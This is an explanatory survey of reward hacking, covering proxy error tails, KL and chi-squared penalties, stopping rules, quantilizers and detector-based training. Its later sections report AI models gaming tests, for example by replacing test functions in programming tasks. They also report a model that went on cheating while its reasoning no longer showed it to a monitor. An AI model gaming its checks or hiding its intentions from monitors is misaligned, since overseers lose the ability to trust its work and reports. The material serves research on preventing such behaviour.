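When errors are normally distributed, a high score most likely comes from a fairly good answer combined with a fairly large error, because either one alone is far less likely to produce it. When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score most likely comes from an ordinary answer with one enormous error. In that case, as the score threshold rises, the average true value of the answers that pass it first increases and then falls back to where it started, even though the error is independent of quality.

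A KL penalty gives little protection in the heavy-tailed case. Suppose the base policy scores above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy behaves the same way, except that one answer in 1,000 scores above 10,000. This raises the average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the base policy of only about 0.02 nats. If instead one answer in 100,000 scores above a million, the average rises as much with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. Nearly all the answers stay the same, so the true value hardly changes. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

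Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic because optimisation achieves nothing, not because it makes things worse than before. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. But when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, they prove that the true value of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that the true value has no upper bound.

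They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On text written by a chatbot, the larger model's scores were close to a normal distribution. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for strings that would get unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one they found in 1 percent of its answers would move more than 13 nats from the base and raise its average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so another string may raise the score as much while moving the policy less.

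If the reward models in the OpenAI experiments resembled these two, their errors were light-tailed, yet true quality still declined. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the errors are not independent of quality, because whatever makes the proxy overrate an answer also makes the answer worse. Even a mild dependence can break the guarantee. Suppose the error has a variance of 4 for middling answers, with true values between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. Very hard selection then picks almost only middling answers with large errors, so the true value of what it picks stays at or below 1. If the error had a variance of 4 for every answer, an answer scoring 20 would have an expected true value of 4, so making the proxy more accurate on the best and worst answers has made it a worse target.

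Capping the proxy score, or reducing it to a few levels, removes heavy tails. This makes sense when extreme scores are mostly mistakes, but capped rewards would give a trading program no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss. Another option is a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which falls much more heavily on behaviour that is very rare under the base policy.

### Stopping when the proxy slows down

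*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the rise and fall geometrically, without assuming anything about noise. It describes a policy by its *occupancy measure*, a list of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits usually counting for less. The average reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of lists. The possible lists fill a region with flat walls, because there is a limit to how often a policy can do anything.

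Suppose a delivery robot wraps a share x of its fragile parcels and speeds through a share y of its corridors, both between 0 and 1. The proxy is 2x + y because fast deliveries score well, but the true reward is 2x − y because speeding damages the building. The robot starts at x = 0 and y = 0 and always changes x and y in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

1. It first moves in the direction (2, 1) until it reaches x = 1 and y = 0.5. The proxy rises from 0 to 2.5 and the true reward from 0 to 1.5.
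2. It cannot wrap more than all the parcels, so it slides along that wall to x = 1 and y = 1. The proxy rises to 3 and the true reward falls to 1.

Moving in the open direction raised both rewards, but moving along the wall raised one and lowered the other. If the angle between two rewards is below 90°, the first stretch of the path, from inside the region to the first wall, always helps. Each new wall then turns the path further from the proxy's direction, and the decline may start at any of these turns.

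Karwowski and colleagues use the slowing of the proxy as a signal to stop. If the designer believes that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, the rule is to stop before the first step for which

(gain in the proxy) / (distance moved) < |R| sin θ

where |R| is the length of the proxy's list of weights. For the robot, |R| is 2.24 and the angle is 53°, so the limit is 1.79. The first stretch gains 2.24 per unit of distance and the second gains 1, so the robot stops at the wall and keeps the true reward of 1.5. The rule uses only proxy scores and never needs a measurement of the true reward.

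It can stop too early, because it guards against every true reward within the angle. Another possible true reward at 53° from the proxy is 0.4x + 2.2y, which rewards speeding. Under that reward the robot would have 1.5 at the wall and 2.6 at the end, so stopping there would give up 42 percent of the final reward.

In experiments on grids, trees and randomly generated environments, the true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3 percent of cases, more often when the two rewards were further apart. The rewards were also randomly generated, so we can't use this figure to predict how often a carefully designed proxy would fail. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. For a language model, the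 occupancy measure would have to include a frequency for every possible text, and nobody can list those frequencies or easily justify a value for θ.

### A stopping procedure

For a large model, the practical alternative is to measure something closer to the true objective at intervals during training. *EvalStop* (2026) tests this in simulations of a service that trains many models at once. Its program tracks each model's scores on separate evaluations and stops the run when they fall. Of the runs it stopped, 98 percent were hacking their reward, and it stopped only 1.5 percent of the healthy runs. Two simpler rules, stopping at a fixed point and stopping when the training loss levelled off, either raised far more false alarms or missed many more bad runs. Because the runs were simulated, these rates may not hold in real training.

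A designer could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a check before training starts, such as ratings by experts on a fixed set of prompts, and keep it out of the reward.
2. Run best-of-n on the base policy first. One large batch of answers gives estimates for every smaller n, so this is much cheaper than training. Divide each gain in the checked score by d. If the best-of-n curve holds, the results lie on a straight line, α − βd, and the peak is at α/(2β). In the earlier example, the values are 0.76 for ten samples and 0.62 for a hundred, which gives the right peak of 2.5. Real measurements are noisy, so the line needs many values of n.
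3. Note the proxy score at that peak. Gao and colleagues found that proxy and gold scores were related in a similar way under both optimisers, although reinforcement learning reached a higher gold score. The proxy score is therefore a better warning mark for a training run than the number of nats.
4. Save the model often, especially early on, and record the proxy score, the KL divergence and the checked score each time.
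5. Stop once the checked score has stayed below its peak for several checks in a row, by more than chance would explain. With 400 comparisons, a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a single fall of 3 points means little. Where a late decline would be costly, stop sooner.
6. Go back to the saved model with the best checked score and test it on new prompts. The highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high, for the same reason that the best of n answers is.

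If the peak is too low to be useful, training for longer will not raise it. The designer can instead collect new comparisons on the current model's answers, retrain the reward model and continue from there. Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the same distance in k rounds rather than one would add β·d·ln k to the true score if the coefficients stay the same from round to round, but they did not test this. With the reinforcement learning coefficients used earlier, two rounds would raise the gain from 1.8 to 3.0.

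A gap between the proxy score and the checked score is not in itself a reason to stop, because regressional failure produces one from the start. Better signs that a run has gone too far are:

- The proxy score keeps rising while the checked score falls.
- The average proxy score rises but the median hardly changes. A few answers with enormous scores may be responsible, so someone should read them.
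- Answers keep getting longer, or start to resemble one another. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, 94 percent of the stories began with the same line at the point where the gold judge rated the model highest. The checked score can miss this kind of damage, so the designer also has to read a sample of the answers.
- The proxy gains less and less for each unit of d. This can also happen in a healthy run that is close to its limit, so it calls for an extra check before anyone stops the run.

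## Keeping behaviour close to where the proxy was checked

Stopping training early limits how far a policy moves from the base policy, but even a small move can lead to behaviour that nobody has checked. A designer can instead let training continue and penalise the policy for doing things that the base policy rarely did. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) work out how large this penalty must be for a rise in the proxy to guarantee a rise in the true reward.

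### Correlation under the base policy

Designers usually choose a proxy that tracks the true objective within the range of ordinary behaviour they have in mind. Laidlaw and colleagues formalise this by defining a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy produces. Outside that range, the proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount.

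They also use the base policy to define reward hacking, which occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. Under this definition, a mediocre policy that still beats the base policy has not hacked its reward.

One of their test cases is a simulated highway with an on-ramp, where a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward is higher when journeys are shorter, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. When the autonomous cars drive much as people do, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. But a policy trained only on speed makes a car stop on the ramp and stay there. Traffic on the highway no longer has to slow down for merging cars, so the average speed rises, but the cars stuck on the ramp never arrive. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the original correlation gave almost no information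 about what would happen if one did.

Learned rewards can also meet the definition. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a reward model's average squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most a fifth of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.8.

### The guarantee

For any policy that never does something the base policy never does, they prove that

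true gain ≥ [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) × χ² ) ] / r

- The *true gain* is the policy's average true reward minus the base policy's, divided by the standard deviation of the true reward under the base policy.
- The *proxy gain* is the same calculation for the proxy.
- χ² is the *chi-squared divergence* between the two policies' occupancy measures (how often each visits each state and takes each action there). To calculate it, divide each frequency under the new policy by the frequency under the base policy, subtract 1, and average the results over everything the new policy does.

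If a policy produces only behaviours that together make up a fifth of the base policy's output, and keeps their relative proportions the same, every ratio is 5 and the divergence is 4.

The proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward plus a remainder, with both rewards measured in standard deviations. The remainder has variance 1 − r² under the base policy. Changing the policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the base policy. The remainder can therefore account for at most √((1 − r²)χ²) of the proxy gain, and the rest must come from the true reward.

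Suppose the correlation is 0.8, so that √(1 − r²) is 0.6. A policy with a divergence of 4 raises the proxy by 1.8 standard deviations. The remainder can explain at most 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 of this, so the true reward has risen by at least (1.8 − 1.2)/0.8 = 0.75 standard deviations. If further training raises the proxy gain to 2.5 and the divergence to 25, the remainder could explain 0.6 × 5 = 3, which is more than the whole gain. The bound is now (2.5 − 3)/0.8 = −0.625, so it no longer guarantees an improvement, although the true reward may still have risen.

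A weaker correlation always lowers the guaranteed true gain, because the larger penalty outweighs the effect of dividing by a smaller r. With a correlation of 0.5, the same proxy gain of 1.8 at a divergence of 4 guarantees a true gain of only 0.14.

The guarantee also depends on how much behaviour had to change to produce each unit of proxy gain, which the correlation alone does not measure. Measure A, which Baker's test rejected, correlated with a company's value at 0.9 because both followed the business cycle. Suppose the useless activity a₂ was normally distributed across managers, and every manager now adds one unit of it. The measure rises by 0.32 standard deviations, the divergence is 1.7 and the bound is −0.28. A larger increase in a₂ would not make the bound positive. But the bound is even lower, at −9.9, for measure B, which had a correlation of only 0.1, when managers add one unit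 of the useful activity a₁, although value rises. To tell the two measures apart, a designer still needs to know what each action causes.

### Why states matter more than single actions

The KL penalty in language model training usually compares how likely the trained policy and the base policy are to take each action in a given situation. Laidlaw and colleagues also compare how often each policy ends up in each situation. In their simulation of patients with type 1 diabetes, a policy decides how much insulin to give. The true reward reflects the patient's health, while the proxy prioritises the cost of insulin. A policy can save money by giving slightly less insulin at each step. Each decision then looks much like the base policy's, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

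A simpler example shows how small differences build up. Suppose a robot patrols a corridor with a one-way door. At each step in the corridor, it has a 1 percent chance of going through the door under the base policy and a 2 percent chance under a new policy, a difference of only about 0.004 nats. After 50 steps, the robot is behind the door 39 percent of the time under the base policy and 64 percent under the new one. If the proxy overrates the room behind the door, a penalty on differences in action choices will hardly discourage the robot from going there.

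Laidlaw and colleagues prove that strengthening the action penalty cannot solve this in general. For almost any way of measuring and scaling differences between actions, there is an environment where some policy raises the penalised proxy and lowers the true reward.

The distinction disappears when a chatbot gives one answer to one prompt, because its answers don't affect which prompts it gets. If the designer treats each token as a separate action, the KL divergence is still the same for actions and states, since only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Neither argument applies to an agent that searches the web or runs programs, because its actions affect what it sees next and their results can vary.

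### Why chi-squared penalises rare behaviour more

The table gives both divergences for a policy that shows only one kind of behaviour, by how often the base policy shows that behaviour.

| Share of the base policy's behaviour | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 1 in 26 | 3.3 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 999 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 999,999 |

When a policy gives answers that are rare under the base policy, KL divergence grows with the logarithm of their rarity, while chi-squared divergence grows with the rarity itself. The difference matters most when the policy only occasionally gives answers that the base policy almost never gives. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, moving one answer in 1,000 to scores above 10,000 raised the KL divergence by only about 0.02 nats. The base policy gives such answers once in a trillion times, so the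 chi-squared divergence is about a million. With a correlation of 0.8, the average proxy score would have to rise by more than 600 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any true improvement.

### Training with the penalty

A program cannot calculate occupancy measures directly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratios with a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats these steps:

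1. Run the current policy and the base policy, and record the states and actions of each.
2. Train the discriminator to predict which policy produced each pair of state and action. Its output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies.
3. Average the ratio minus 1 over the current policy's behaviour to estimate χ².
4. Subtract (λ/√χ²) × (ratio − 1) from the proxy reward for each action.
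5. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, using the reduced rewards.

In the theory, λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). With a standard deviation of 1, a correlation r of 0.8 and a divergence of 4, the penalty is 1.2 points for behaviour 5 times as common as under the base policy, and 29.7 points for behaviour 100 times as common.

The ratio can become enormous, so the researchers cap the penalty in step 4 and ignore the most extreme 1 percent of values at each end when they estimate χ². Without any cap, numerical errors stopped training. But the cap also keeps the penalty from growing for the rarest behaviour, where it should be largest according to the theory.

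They tested the method on the traffic and glucose simulations and three other tasks. In a pandemic simulation, the policy sets lockdown rules and the proxy leaves out their political cost. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. In the last task, a language model answers prompts. The proxy is a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model stands in for the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

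| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | as for actions | 6.86 |
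| Proxy, chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | as for actions | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty made every policy do far worse than the base policy. Policies trained with the chi-squared occupancy penalty did better than the base policy in all four tasks where the researchers used it. In the traffic and glucose tasks, they gained about 85 percent of the improvement that came from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic task they gained only 11 percent. The tomato robot did better with the penalty than when trained on the true reward, so the bottom row is not a strict upper limit.

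Most of the benefit in the glucose task came from comparing states instead of actions, since KL and chi-squared penalties on occupancy did about equally well. The choice of divergence mattered more in the tomato task. With the language model, the chi-squared penalty's main advantage was consistency. GPT-4o-mini, used as a separate judge, rated the trained model's answers above the base model's 52 to 54 percent of the time in all five chi-squared runs. With the KL penalty, the range was 12 to 54 percent because reward hacking occurred in one run.

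These results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward in each case. A designer who cannot measure the true reward could not choose the strength that way. The choice makes a large difference. In traffic, a quarter of the best strength gave −54, almost as bad as no penalty. In the glucose task, five times the best strength gave −113, which is worse than the base policy.

### Quantilizers

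A *quantilizer* limits rare behaviour without a penalty. It ranks the base policy's possible actions by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q (the top tenth if q is 0.1), weighted by how likely the base policy was to take each action. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the method, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises.

A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the base policy to take any given action, so its expected loss is at most 1/q times the base policy's. Suppose one in 10,000 of the base policy's actions causes a $1 million loss that the proxy ignores. The base policy then loses $100 per action on average, and a 0.1-quantilizer loses at most $1,000 on average. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action could lose $1 million every time. To rely on this limit, the designer needs to know that the base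 policy seldom takes the dangerous action, but not which action it is.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely. But a quantilizer gets a higher proxy score under the same limit. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten answers averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, while a random pick from the top tenth averages 1.76. Taylor showed that quantilization is the best strategy under such a limit on expected harm. Since the limit must hold whichever actions turn out to be harmful, no action can be more than 1/q times as likely as before. The highest score then comes from making the best actions as likely as that allows and never taking the rest.

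A quantilizer's chi-squared divergence from the base policy is 1/q − 1, so the correlation bound also applies to quantilizers. The table gives gains in standard deviations for a correlation of 0.8 and normally distributed proxy scores.

| Fraction kept | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if both rewards are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Top 30% | 1.16 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
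| Top 20% | 1.40 | 0.25 | 1.12 |
| Top 10% | 1.76 | −0.06 | 1.40 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | −4.13 | 2.13 |

A designer who wants a guarantee from the correlation alone would keep about the top third. One who is confident that the relationship stays the same at the top of the range would keep a much smaller fraction. In the forum thread *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, one contributor argues that if the proxy becomes unreliable fast enough as its score rises, the best policy also avoids the very highest scores.

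MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers perform badly in repeated games. An agent that quantilizes each of twenty decisions at 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions up to 100 billion billion times as likely, so a harmful plan made up of ordinary steps could become likely. Quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Suppose the base policy causes $100 of harm and $101 of benefit on average, and the proxy counts neither. A 0.1-quantilizer could raise the average harm to as much as $1,000 without keeping the benefit that had outweighed it.

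*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) makes this condition precise by splitting the true reward into the proxy and an unstated part. If the unstated part is never positive and averages −k under the base policy, a quantilizer's true reward is at least its proxy score minus k/q. With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the quantilizer must score more than 9 points above the base policy on the proxy before its guarantee beats that of imitating the base policy. If the unstated part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitation has any guarantee.

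Carey tested quantilizers that learned by imitating the highest-scoring recordings of human play:

- In Mountain Car, the proxy rewarded a car for being further to the right. An agent trained on it stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish.
- In Hopper, it rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward. The trained agent fell over.
- In Video Pinball, it was the game score, and the designer did not want the agent to trap the ball between two bumpers. The trained agent did exactly that.

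Quantilizers earned more true reward than the proxy-trained agent in all three games. They beat plain imitation of all the recordings only in Hopper, where the advantage was clear only when they kept the top 1 percent of recordings. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation. The poor result in Pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied, may be partly due to a shortage of examples, since the top 1 percent of 380 recordings is about four.

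### Penalties for rarely seen states

Reversing the sign of a count bonus turns a reward for novelty into a penalty for unfamiliarity:

penalty(s) = β / √( n(s) + 1 )

Here n(s) is the number of times state s appears in the base policy's records. The count has to stay fixed during training, or the agent could reduce the penalty by visiting the state repeatedly. The penalty is β for an unseen state and about 0.01β for one that appears 10,000 times.

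Designers use such penalties in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns only from fixed records. The penalty shrinks at about the same rate as the uncertainty about a state's reward, so subtracting it gives a cautious estimate of that reward. Offline algorithms lack data, but Laidlaw and colleagues point out that their own problem is different because a proxy can be wrong however much data the designer has. They leave open whether offline methods would also prevent reward hacking.

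A count penalty may fall short when the proxy's errors are large, because the penalty for each step is never more than β. If β is 10 and the proxy overrates an unseen state by 50 points, the agent still gains 40 points by going there. A designer who fears very large errors should therefore forbid unseen states altogether.

The penalty also does not depend on how often the *new* policy visits a state. Suppose the base tomato robot passes through the sprinkler in 1 percent of a million recorded steps, a count of 10,000. A robot that stands in the sprinkler all day then receives a penalty of only about 0.01β per step, even though its chi-squared divergence from the base policy is at least 99. A count penalty therefore discourages visits to unfamiliar states but does little to stop an agent from visiting a familiar state far more often than the base policy did.

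Its advantage is simplicity, since the designer can calculate every penalty before training and doesn't need a discriminator. As with novelty bonuses, the result depends on which features the program counts. If it counts only a car's speed, a car that has stopped on a ramp looks the same as one waiting at a red light.

### Training against the worst plausible proxy

A correlation of 0.8 is compatible with many different true rewards. In April 2026, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, proposed training the policy against the worst of them. At each step, the program works out which reward with the required correlation would make the current policy look worst, then updates the policy to do better on it. The worst reward has an exact formula, so the program doesn't need to search for it. Maximising the worst case amounts to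 maximising

r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

where P is the proxy gain in standard deviations. This expression is also a lower bound on the true gain, and it is tighter than the one in *Correlated Proxies* because it doesn't treat the change needed to raise the proxy as suspect. In the earlier examples, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.75 to 0.92 at a divergence of 4, and from −0.625 to −0.60 at a divergence of 25. The formula for the best case has a plus sign in place of the minus. At a divergence of 25, the true reward could therefore have fallen by 0.60 standard deviations or risen by 4.60.

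The two bounds reach zero at the same point, so the tighter one never guarantees an improvement where the other does not. It does give a better figure for the size of an improvement.

Liu and colleagues also found a fault in how ORPO estimated the ratios. Its discriminator got too few updates in each round, so the policy still visited some states that the base policy never reached. They compared their method with the original ORPO and with a version whose discriminator trained for longer. The table shows the average true reward, with the glucose figures in thousands. It is not directly comparable with the earlier table because the base policies' scores differ.

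| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −1,004 | −12.0 | −79.7 | 15.97 | 5.96 |
| ORPO | −666 | −12.8 | −49.7 | 16.51 | 9.10 |
| ORPO, longer discriminator training | −799 | −11.1 | −48.3 | not run | 7.96 |
| Worst case | −750 | −11.0 | −48.2 | 16.32 | 8.24 |
| Worst case, known features | −675 | −9.9 | not run | not run | not run |

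The original ORPO achieved a higher true reward than the general worst-case method in three of the five tasks. But the worst-case method improved on the base policy in all five, while ORPO made the pandemic policy worse.

The difference is much larger on the worst plausible reward, which the worst-case method optimises. In traffic, ORPO's worst case was about 19,600 standard deviations below the base policy, compared with 268 for the worst-case method. For the language model, the figures were 1.84 and 0.10. Both methods' worst cases were below the base policy in every task, so neither method guaranteed an improvement, but the worst-case method limited the possible damage.

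The results also depend heavily on the correlation the designer assumes. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 in the traffic task, and only 0.3 and 0.4 produced a better policy than the base policy. They chose 0.3 because it had the best worst-case score, which they could compare across values without using the true reward. This is a more realistic way to tune the method than choosing the penalty with the highest true reward.

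They suggest that a designer who can measure the true reward on a sample of the base policy's behaviour should estimate the correlation from that sample and use the lower end of its confidence interval. If 100 cases give a correlation of 0.8, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. Using 0.72 instead of 0.8 lowers the guaranteed gain in the first example from 0.75 to about 0.56 under the original bound.

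### When the best behaviour is unfamiliar

The main objection to all these methods is that they penalise rare behaviour even when it is good. If human drivers have never tried a safer way of merging, a policy that discovers it will look as unusual as one that blocks the ramp. The methods also don't discourage harm that is already common. If the recorded drivers often speed, a policy that speeds stays close to the base.

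Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their bound cannot guarantee an improvement that requires something the base policy never does. They also construct cases where the base policy sometimes takes the right actions and another policy beats it on both the proxy and the true reward, yet the bound guarantees no improvement for any policy. They reply that training subtracts a penalty instead of forbidding unusual behaviour, so a large enough proxy gain can outweigh the penalty, and that the policy improved a great deal in the glucose task. The limitation looks more serious in the pandemic task, where training on the true reward found a far better policy than any penalised run did.

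A quantilizer's chance of finding an unusual solution is at most a fixed multiple of the base policy's chance. If the base policy makes a particular discovery once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer makes it at most once in 10,000. Taylor partly addresses this by defining a domain in which the quantilizer must have a low impact and letting it have a larger impact elsewhere. This helps only if the designer can say in advance where the dangerous effects would be. With a count penalty, the designer can have people demonstrate promising but unfamiliar behaviour under supervision and add the records to the count. This lowers the penalty for that behaviour, but the designer must also check the proxy on those records, because a higher count does not make the proxy more accurate.

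Liu and colleagues accept that guarding against every reward that correlates with the proxy can make a policy too cautious, because many of those rewards are absurd, such as one that punishes cars for passing a particular lamp post. They therefore consider only true rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. This version produced the best pandemic policy in their comparison. When the true reward could use only the proxy's features, its worst case also beat the base policy, by 0.20 standard deviations in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. When they allowed features that the proxy had left out, such as political cost, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. Ruling out some possible rewards gives the policy more room to behave in unfamiliar ways, but the guarantee no longer holds if the true reward is one of those ruled out.

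A designer can also move the base policy in stages. Suppose the best behaviour makes up one case in 25 under the base policy, and the correlation is 0.8. Reaching it in one step requires a divergence of 24, and the proxy must rise by more than 2.9 standard deviations to guarantee any improvement. The designer could instead train to a divergence of 4, measure the true reward on the new policy's behaviour, and make that policy the new base. If the correlation is still 0.8, a second step of the same size reaches the target, and each step needs a proxy gain of only 1.2 standard deviations. The designer has to measure the true reward again at every stage and, if the correlation has dropped, repair the proxy before going further.

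## Choosing which measures to train on and which to keep for checking

A designer needs a measure that stays reliable during training to decide when to stop, or whether a trained policy can serve as the next base. But designers may also want to train on a measure that identifies bad behaviour well, and doing so may make it unreliable as a check.

A *held-out measure* is one that the designer keeps out of training and uses only for checking. Designers face the choice of what to hold out most often with *detectors*, which are programs or models that flag unwanted behaviour. Some detectors are language models that judge an answer or the reasoning written before it. Others are *probes*, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers a model's network computes as it processes text.

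### What each use of a detector teaches

A developer whose detector flags some of a model's answers can respond in three main ways:

- Watch the flags and have people investigate. The training algorithm learns nothing from the detector.
- Drop the flagged answers from training. The model gets no reward for them, but any bad answer without a flag still earns its full reward.
- Subtract a penalty for each flag. Training now pushes the model away from flagged answers, towards whatever the detector passes. A penalty that grows with the detector's score teaches more still, because even a small change in an answer changes the reward.

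A developer can also apply the detector to finished models and discard those that fail. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, by Matt MacDermott, uses an example to show why this differs from a penalty. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) summarises the example. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning.) Suppose only 10 percent of training methods produce a model with the intended aims, and 90 percent of those models pass the detector's test, as do 10 percent of the others. Out of 100 models, 9 good ones and 9 bad ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50 percent chance of being good. If the developer instead penalises failure during training, and passing the test is much easier than acquiring the right aims, nearly every model passes and the chance stays at about 10 percent.

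The example assumes that the test is easy to satisfy in the wrong way. Discarding models also means many training runs, since only 18 in 100 pass and the developer needs between five and six runs for each one kept. The 50 percent figure holds only if the developer chooses each new method without regard to earlier results, because repeatedly adjusting one method until it passes is optimising for the test by hand.

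Passing a second test with the same error rates would raise the chance that a model is good from 50 to 90 percent if the second test's mistakes were independent of the first's. If half of the bad models that passed the first test also passed the second, the chance would rise only to 64 percent. The value of a held-out measure therefore depends on how much its mistakes overlap with those of the training measures.

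### Penalising written reasoning

The best-known evidence on penalties is OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). OpenAI was training a model to repair software until all its tests passed, and used another model, GPT-4o, to check for cheating. GPT-4o caught far more cheating when it could read the trained model's reasoning as well as its actions, because the reasoning often contained explicit plans to cheat. During training, the model found two ways of cheating that worked on nearly every task, and staff fixed the faults that allowed them.

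In a separate experiment, OpenAI lowered the reward whenever the monitor flagged the model's reasoning. The model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than one trained without the penalty. But the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained, so a developer who watched only the flags would have concluded that cheating had nearly stopped.

The monitor in this experiment read only the model's reasoning, because OpenAI wanted to study pressure on reasoning in isolation. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports a comment by Josh Levy, who argues that this made it easier for the model to satisfy the monitor than to stop cheating, and that a monitor with access to the model's actions might have produced honest work instead. OpenAI recommended against strong pressure on reasoning. It found that light pressure could help, but urged extreme caution even then, because a developer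 would struggle to tell when a model had begun to hide its intentions.

### Three tasks with known loopholes

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, varied the detector and the way training used it. They built three tasks with a deliberate flaw in the reward:

| Task | What earns reward | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | A program can replace the test function with its own |
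| Medical questions | 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient | The patient suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time |
| Short biographies | Detail, accuracy and quality | Detail counts double, so inventing facts pays |

They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, without written reasoning. They repeated each setting ten times with different random seeds, which change the order of the training data, among other things. A run counted as cheating if exploits came to outnumber correct answers or if the model's answers collapsed. All ten programming runs without a detector counted as cheating.

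The researchers then subtracted 3 points whenever a detector flagged a program. One detector was a probe trained on examples of deception that had nothing to do with programming. The other was a judge, a 235-billion-parameter model given a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole. With either penalty, the model still cheated in most runs. The models trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than the original model, and those trained against the probe solved slightly fewer.

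For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated detectors with accuracies of 90, 70 and 50 percent by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The 90 and 70 percent versions prevented cheating and preserved what the model learned about programming at least as well as real detectors of the same or higher accuracy.

### When cheating stops paying

A simple calculation explains part of this. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points before penalties. At the stage when cheating usually took off, the model solved about 35 percent of problems honestly. With a detector that is right 90 percent of the time, the average rewards are

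cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest attempts earn more reward on average, even though the detector penalises some of them by mistake. If the detector's accuracy is a, cheating earns 3.5 − 3a and an honest attempt earns 1.55 − 3(1 − a). A detector with random errors therefore has to be right more than 82.5 percent of the time for honest attempts to earn more. At 70 percent, cheating earns 1.4 and an honest attempt earns 0.65.

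For real detectors, overall accuracy can mislead, because the rate of catching cheats may differ from the rate of clearing honest work. If the model solves a share s of problems, honesty pays better when

penalty × (share of cheats caught − share of honest attempts flagged) > 3 × (1 − s)

With a penalty of 3 and s at 0.35, the difference in brackets must exceed 0.65 for cheating to bring less reward than honesty. On prepared examples, the judge was 86 percent accurate, but it caught only 67 percent of cheats and flagged 3.5 percent of honest programs, a difference of 0.64. The probe caught 51 percent of cheats and flagged 10 percent of honest programs, a difference of 0.41. On these figures, cheating already brought slightly more reward than honesty under the judge and much more under the probe, before the model had adapted to either.

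So the judge's failure doesn't by itself show that the model learned to get past it. The probe is a better test, because its difference of 0.41 almost matches the 0.40 of the simulated detector with 70 percent accuracy. The simulated detector still did at least as well as the probe, which suggests that both the number and the pattern of a detector's errors matter.

### Random and systematic errors

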